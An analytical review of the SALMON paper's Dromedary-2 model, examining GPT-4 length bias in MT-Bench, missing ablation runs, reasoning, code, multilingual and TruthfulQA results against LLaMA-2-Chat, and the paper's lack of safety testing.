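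### Answer length and GPT-4's preferences

Length is the main alternative explanation for the improvement from PPO. Dromedary-2's training rewarded longer answers to general questions and encouraged answers with an overview, key points and a closing summary. If GPT-4 grades such answers higher regardless of their content, PPO could have raised the MT-Bench score without making the assistant more useful.

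GPT-4 very likely prefers long answers. The *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, from Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group that made the benchmark, warns that GPT-4 may favor longer outputs. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists this preference among the benchmark's "fundamental limitations", even though the team had validated its method against 20,000 human annotations. MT-Bench may encourage the preference by instructing GPT-4 to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities.

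Sun and colleagues do not report the average length of any model's answers. They do print four MT-Bench answers from before and after PPO, which give these approximate word counts:

| Prompt | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| The remainder problem | 110 | 155 |
| Why go to Mars, in the voice of Elon Musk | 145 | 285 |
| Superposition and entanglement | 115 | 295 |
| GDP, inflation and unemployment | 225 | More than 360 |

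The paper cuts off the last answer, so its full length is unknown. The other three post-PPO answers all end with a summary, and none of the four pre-PPO answers does. Four selected examples can't establish an average, but they fit the reward's expected effect.

Some improvements have nothing to do with length, such as the corrected answer to the remainder problem and the response to a prompt that asks the model to speak as Elon Musk. Before PPO, the model said it could not fully emulate a real person, then gave a general answer. After PPO, it began "As Elon Musk, I believe" and stayed in the role for at least the opening, although the rest reads more like an encyclopedia than like Musk. A judge would have good reason to grade both answers higher at any length.

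*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested the role of length more directly, by training policies with a reward that depended only on answer length. This reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the supervised models. The experiment used other models and data, so it can't show how much of Dromedary-2's 0.46 points came from length. But it shows that a gain in judged quality after PPO is weak evidence that the reward model measured quality. For SALMON that evidence is weaker still, because its reward included an explicit length bonus.

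Length may not explain everything. GPT-4 also favored long answers on AlpacaEval, where Dromedary-2 lost to LLaMA-2-Chat. A length effect could fit that result only if LLaMA-2-Chat's answers were even longer, or if they were better enough in other ways to outweigh the difference in length. PPO's larger gain on second answers is also hard to attribute to length alone, since many follow-ups ask for a specific change rather than more material.

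The SALMON run on LLaMA-2-Chat is more ambiguous. After 100 steps of PPO with the same reward model, its MT-Bench score rose by only 0.07. If longer answers easily raised GPT-4's grades, LLaMA-2-Chat should perhaps have gained more. But its answers may already have been long, and Sun and colleagues don't say whether they used the length bonus in that run.

### Correcting for length

In 2024, AlpacaEval's maintainers added length-controlled win rates. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length between the two answers, then calculate the win rate it predicts for answers of equal length. For example, if GPT-4 prefers a model's answers 60% of the time (0.41 in log-odds) and extra length accounts for 0.30 of this in the statistical model, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

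The length correction is imperfect because longer answers sometimes win by including something the user needed, and a statistical adjustment can't fully separate that from padding. Still, length-controlled scores for Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat would be more informative than the uncorrected ones in the SALMON paper. The newer version of AlpacaEval also replaced Text-Davinci-003 with a GPT-4 model as the opponent. Strong assistants beat Text-Davinci-003 around 90% of the time, so a stronger opponent leaves more room for their scores to differ.

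Newer judges have such problems too. On the correctness tests in *JudgeBench* (2024), a GPT-4o judge that wrote its own reference answer before comparing the two responses scored only 56.57% overall. MT-Bench makes the task easier by supplying reference answers for its mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. *FairJudge* (2026), which tries to build a less biased judge, still calls robustness and generalization open challenges for the field.

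A judge's preference for length can also depend on its instructions. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same three models favored the longer answers with a rubric and the shorter ones without it. GPT-4's grades from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how another judge would have graded the answers. Regrading the same answers with several current models and different instructions would be inexpensive.

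### The missing runs

The most useful missing experiment is a PPO run without the length bonus. If the score stayed near 7.37, the principles and the reward model would account for most of the gain, but the closer it fell to 6.91, the less they would account for. A run with the length bonus and no reward model, as in *A Long Way to Go*, would show how much of the gain the bonus could produce alone. Together, the two runs would also show whether the reward model and the bonus worked better in combination, for example because the reward model penalized padding that the bonus alone would have encouraged.

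Sun and colleagues could have partly tested, without any further training, whether length produced the improvement. The length term penalized longer answers to reasoning questions, so if length was the cause, PPO should have helped much less in MT-Bench's reasoning and mathematics categories than in writing or the humanities. They already had the grades to check this. They could also have compared the change in each answer's grade with the change in its length.

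The paper also lacks a run that tests SALMON's central idea, conditioning the reward model on written principles. Sun and colleagues could have averaged the judge's ten scores for each pair of answers into one label, trained an ordinary reward model on those labels after the same preference pretraining, and run PPO with the same prompts and bonuses. Dromedary-2's lead over that policy would measure how much the principles added. Without this comparison, the 0.46-point gain could come from having any reasonable reward model. The flexibility of written principles might still justify using them, but it wouldn't show that they improve chat quality.

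Each of these runs would need several random seeds. Suppose, for illustration, that MT-Bench scores from repeated runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of 0.21, so a real effect of 0.2 points could not be reliably distinguished from chance. Averaging four runs of each recipe would halve the standard error. PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model was expensive in 2023, so running it once is understandable, but a score from one run is limited evidence about the recipe.

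Finally, Sun and colleagues used no human raters. They call human evaluation the gold standard, note that it is "not always scalable and reproducible", and leave it to future work. Even a small study would have helped. With 400 prompts and one judgment on each, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 points, so the study could just about distinguish a 55% preference for one model from an even split. Meta collected far more judgments than that for training. The study would not have compromised SALMON's claim either, because labels used only for testing don't train the model.

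Human raters might also be swayed by length, so a study that uses them should report how long the answers were. People would still judge better than GPT-4 whether the extra sections and summaries that PPO added are worth reading.

### The lack of an independent test

No one outside the project seems to have published an evaluation of Dromedary-2. The Self-Align team's model card lists the benchmarks but gives no scores, so all of these results come from the SALMON paper.

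Anyone who wanted to reproduce the reported scores would have to choose between two sets of weights. Sun's Hugging Face page lists a v0 and a v1, both dated October 11, 2023, and neither the paper nor the model card identifies which produced the scores. The card's title refers to v1, but its sample code loads v0. A tester who missed the advice on GitHub against merging the released weights into the base model could also get a low score and wrongly conclude that the original result was inflated.

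## Reasoning, coding, languages and truthfulness compared

Sun and colleagues also tested Dromedary-2 on questions with fixed answers, where a judge's preference for longer responses matters less. They followed the protocol from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which compares datasets for fine-tuning assistants.

Big-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, which a model answers either directly or after writing out its reasoning. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and the score is the percentage that the model's code solves in one attempt. TydiQA asks questions in 11 languages about a passage that contains the answer. The numbers in brackets are differences from the base model:

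| Test | LLaMA-2-70b (base) | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, direct answers | 53.1 | 51.4 (−1.7) | 43.1 (−10.0) |
| BBH, written reasoning | 57.7 | 66.3 (+8.6) | 52.2 (−5.5) |
| HumanEval | 31.5 | 40.6 (+9.1) | 35.0 (+3.5) |
| TydiQA | 63.5 | 64.3 (+0.8) | 27.9 (−35.6) |

Dromedary-2 beats LLaMA-2-Chat on every row, but for different reasons. On direct BBH and TydiQA, Dromedary-2 scores about the same as its base model. It leads there, by a very wide margin on TydiQA, because LLaMA-2-Chat scores far below that base model. SALMON avoided this loss but did not teach Dromedary-2 languages. On written reasoning and code, Dromedary-2 scores well above the base model, so its training seems to have improved these skills.

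The HumanEval gain is the less certain of the two, because 9.1 points is only about 15 problems. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 5 points. Dromedary-2's lead over LLaMA-2-Chat is about nine problems, or roughly one standard error.

### A second measurement of the same models

In November 2023, many of the same researchers who had designed the protocol ran it on LLaMA-2-70b and LLaMA-2-Chat. Some of the results, which Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, report, are quite different from SALMON's:

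| Model and test | Sun and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, BBH with written reasoning | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, BBH with written reasoning | 52.2 | 49.0 |
| Base model, TydiQA | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, TydiQA | 27.9 | 44.4 |

The first row matters most, because if the base model's true score is 66.0, Dromedary-2's 66.3 is almost no improvement. SALMON's 57.7 for the base model may be too low, since Wang and colleagues measured 58.1 for the older and slightly smaller LLaMA-65B. Writing out its reasoning also raised the base model's score by only 4.6 points in SALMON's results, compared with 11.9 for LLaMA-65B in Wang and colleagues' results. Sun and colleagues gave the base model the same prompt as Dromedary-2 "for a fair comparison", but a prompt suited to an assistant may not suit a base model.

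Either way, Dromedary-2 leads LLaMA-2-Chat on this test by 14 to 17 points. But most of that lead may come from points LLaMA-2-Chat lost, as on direct BBH and TydiQA.

The two sets of TydiQA results agree on the base model but differ by 16.5 points on LLaMA-2-Chat. The chat model scores 18 points below the base model in one set and 36 points below it in the other. Since the weights are identical, this gap suggests that the score depends heavily on how the tester prompts a chat model.

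### Lost ability or the wrong format

TydiQA's score, called F1, measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model produced. If the reference is "1889" and the model replies "Workers completed it in 1889", recall is 1, precision is 1/5, and F1 is 0.33, although the answer is correct. A correct answer in English to a question in Finnish could score close to zero. LLaMA-2-Chat may therefore have lost points for giving long answers or switching to English, as well as for misunderstanding the passage.

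BBH has a similar weakness. When a model writes out its reasoning, the scoring program takes the first word after "So the answer is" as the answer, or the entire response if that phrase is missing. A model that reasons correctly but phrases its conclusion differently will usually get no credit.

The scores of stronger models support this concern. Sun and colleagues list GPT-4 at 50.9 on direct BBH, below the LLaMA-2 base model, and ChatGPT at 51.9 on TydiQA, almost 12 points below the same base model. GPT-4's direct BBH score comes from a smaller sample of questions. GPT-4 scored 88.0 when it could write out its reasoning, so its lower direct score is unlikely to mean that the base model reasons better. Base models are good at continuing a pattern of examples, which helps on these tests.

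So Dromedary-2 may have kept both the base model's knowledge of languages and its tendency to copy the format of the examples. That tendency is useful to a developer who wants short answers that a program can read. For someone chatting in Finnish, the difference between the two assistants is probably smaller than you would expect from the 36-point gap.

### What might have preserved the base model's scores

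LLaMA-2-Chat's pattern of losses is common among chat models, even those trained without RLHF. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on ShareGPT conversations alone, its TydiQA score fell from 56.8 to 31.6 and its direct BBH score fell from 46.2 to 40.0. Fine-tuning it instead on a mixture of human-written datasets, including the FLAN collection of language tasks, raised TydiQA slightly to 58.3 and direct BBH to 53.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model loses abilities that its fine-tuning data doesn't require.

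Dromedary-2's prompts covered more of these abilities. About a quarter came from FLAN and the similar T0 collection, and another 10,000 from the multilingual OpenAssistant collection. The base model also generated its own SFT answers under Self-Align, and training on these should have changed it less than training on ChatGPT's answers would have.

QLoRA is another plausible cause. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-70b on the same dataset with QLoRA and by updating all the weights. Updating all the weights lowered the TydiQA score from 62.6 to 53.6, while QLoRA lowered it only to 60.9. QLoRA also scored higher on BBH with written reasoning, 71.6 against 68.4. SALMON used QLoRA throughout, which may have preserved the model's language abilities as a side effect.

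Dromedary-2's reinforcement learning stage also used a Multilingual principle and a bonus for answering in the prompt's language. Preference training can seriously damage multilingual performance. When Ivison and colleagues trained their fully fine-tuned model further on mostly English preference pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model, its TydiQA score fell by another 17.8 points, to 35.8. If PPO would have hurt Dromedary-2 in the same way, the language bonus may have prevented it. But PPO may have been harmless anyway, because it ran for only 100 to 200 steps and through QLoRA.

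*Llama 2* reports that adding about 100,000 safety examples to 900,000 helpfulness examples left the average helpfulness score unchanged, which is some evidence that safety training did not cause LLaMA-2-Chat's losses. However, that score came from Meta's own reward model and might not reflect a decline in Finnish.

The gains on reasoning and code have just as many possible causes. The MATH prompts and the Consistent Reasoning principle may both have helped during PPO. Before that, one of the Self-Align principles already required step-by-step justifications before the answer, as BBH with written reasoning does. For code, ordinary fine-tuning could be enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations, which include requests for programming help, raised LLaMA-65B's HumanEval score from 23.5 to 30.8. That is a gain of 7.3 points without any reinforcement learning,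 compared with 9.1 for Dromedary-2.

Sun and colleagues tested the pre-PPO version of Dromedary-2 on MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, but they give no results for it on BBH, HumanEval or TydiQA. Without those scores, nobody can say whether reinforcement learning with written principles improved reasoning, left it unchanged or made it slightly worse. The paper also leaves out the protocol's grade-school mathematics test, which would have shown whether the MATH prompts had the intended effect.

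### TruthfulQA and the option of declining

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, according to *TruthFlow* (2025), a later paper on making models more truthful. The questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. One fine-tuned GPT-3 model judges whether each answer is true, and another judges whether it is informative.

The second judgment is necessary because a model can avoid every falsehood by giving only noncommittal answers. "I have no comment" counts as truthful. In the benchmark's original results, published in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a model with 125 million parameters gave truthful answers 43.6% of the time, but only 10.3% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The same can happen with larger models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of two sizes on ShareGPT, the 30-billion-parameter version was more truthful than the 13-billion one (81.4%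 against 68.5%) but much less informative, and its combined score was lower (52.5% against 60.0%).

Dromedary-2 was truthful 98% of the time, and truthful and informative 84% of the time. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of answers that were truthful but uninformative. The results for four models then divide as follows, with each figure accurate to about a point because the originals are rounded:

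| Model | False | Truthful but uninformative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before PPO | 11% | 14% | 75% |
| Dromedary-2 | 2% | 14% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Vicuna-13b | 16% | 0% | 84% |

PPO seems to have made the model more truthful. False answers fell by 9 points and useful truthful ones rose by 9, while uninformative ones stayed level, so the gain did not come simply from declining to answer more often. The same judges scored both versions, and the change is more than four standard errors. This is the best evidence in the SALMON paper that reinforcement learning improved something other than GPT-4's ratings of the answers.

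The Candor principle probably contributed to this result, because it favors answers that explain what is wrong with a question, and many of these questions are based on misconceptions. The result is therefore a fair test of whether the principles worked, but a weaker test of honesty on other subjects.

Sun and colleagues call Dromedary-2's score of 0.84 a new state of the art, but Vicuna-13b, a much smaller model, has the same score. Vicuna answered nearly every question and was wrong on about one in six, whereas Dromedary-2 was rarely wrong but gave an uninformative answer to about one in seven. For medical questions, for example, most people would prefer an uninformative answer to a wrong one.

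LLaMA-2-Chat's combined score is 0.64 and the base model's is 0.50. Sun and colleagues took both from Meta's paper and warn that Meta's judge may differ from theirs. ChatGPT, which both teams tested, is a rough check on this. It scored 0.80 with Sun and colleagues and 0.78 with Meta, so the two judges probably give similar scores. But Ivison and colleagues got 38.2% for the base model where *Llama 2* reports 50.18%, a gap of 12 points on the same weights. Dromedary-2's 20-point lead is larger than that gap, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. More than half of the lead existed before PPO.

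### Invented facts and reasoning errors

Dromedary-2 scored 98% for truthfulness, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it still occasionally invents information and makes reasoning errors. They suggest connecting the reward model to fact-checking tools. They also say that the policy is limited to the base model's knowledge, and that retrieving documents might help with recent events.

The admission is consistent with the TruthfulQA score. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors, which is a different failure from inventing citations. Avoiding popular errors takes caution and a little general knowledge. One answer in the paper's appendix, generated before PPO training, discusses professional football players' cognitive ability and relies on a study from the University of North Carolina and another in the *Journal of Sports Sciences*. It gives no author, title or year for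 either, so a reader cannot easily check whether they exist.

A model can score much higher for truthfulness on TruthfulQA than for factual recall. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with another DeepSeek model as judge. On TruthfulQA, 70.13% of the tested model's answers were truthful and 63.16% were informative. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it answered 3.95% of the questions correctly.

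That 70.13% does not mean Dromedary-2 is more truthful than current models, since the newer model is small and was tested with a different judge and prompt. Dromedary-2's scores are best judged by the standards of 2023, when they were good for an open model trained without a stronger assistant's answers. Even then, GPT-4 scored 85.7 on HumanEval, more than twice Dromedary-2's score.

### No test of harmful requests

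LLaMA-2-Chat's developers put much of their effort into safety, which none of these tests measures. *Llama 2* reports that, besides training the safety reward model, they fine-tuned the assistant on written examples of safe answers. More than 350 people tried to provoke harmful answers, and the number of successful attacks each tester could write per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the 7-billion-parameter model. Meta then collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts and had three people rate each answer for safety violations.

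Sun and colleagues report nothing comparable for Dromedary-2. They used HHH Eval, which is multiple-choice, on other models trained with SALMON. The appendix prints answers to a few red-teaming prompts, but these are cherry-picked and come from the model before PPO.

PPO could have changed how the model handles such requests. A 50-token refusal gets a length bonus of 0.24, while a detailed 600-token answer gets 2.93. If the training program treated harmful requests as general questions, the reward model had to prefer the refusal by more than 2.69 points, a confidence of about 94%, for the refusal to score higher. Drawing the Ethical principle more often has the opposite effect and favors refusals. Testing would be needed to determine which effect was stronger.

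The paper that supplied LLaMA-2-Chat's TruthfulQA score also reports results on ToxiGen, which uses prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups. Toxic answers fell from 24.60% for the base model to 0.01% for LLaMA-2-Chat. Sun and colleagues could have run this test too, but it would not have been enough, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on ShareGPT lowered its rate of toxic answers from 82.6% to 2.5% without any training aimed specifically at safety. Sun and colleagues could have run a better test by giving the finished model a few hundred prompts from Anthropic's public red-teaming collection, the source of their printed examples, and counting the harmful answers.
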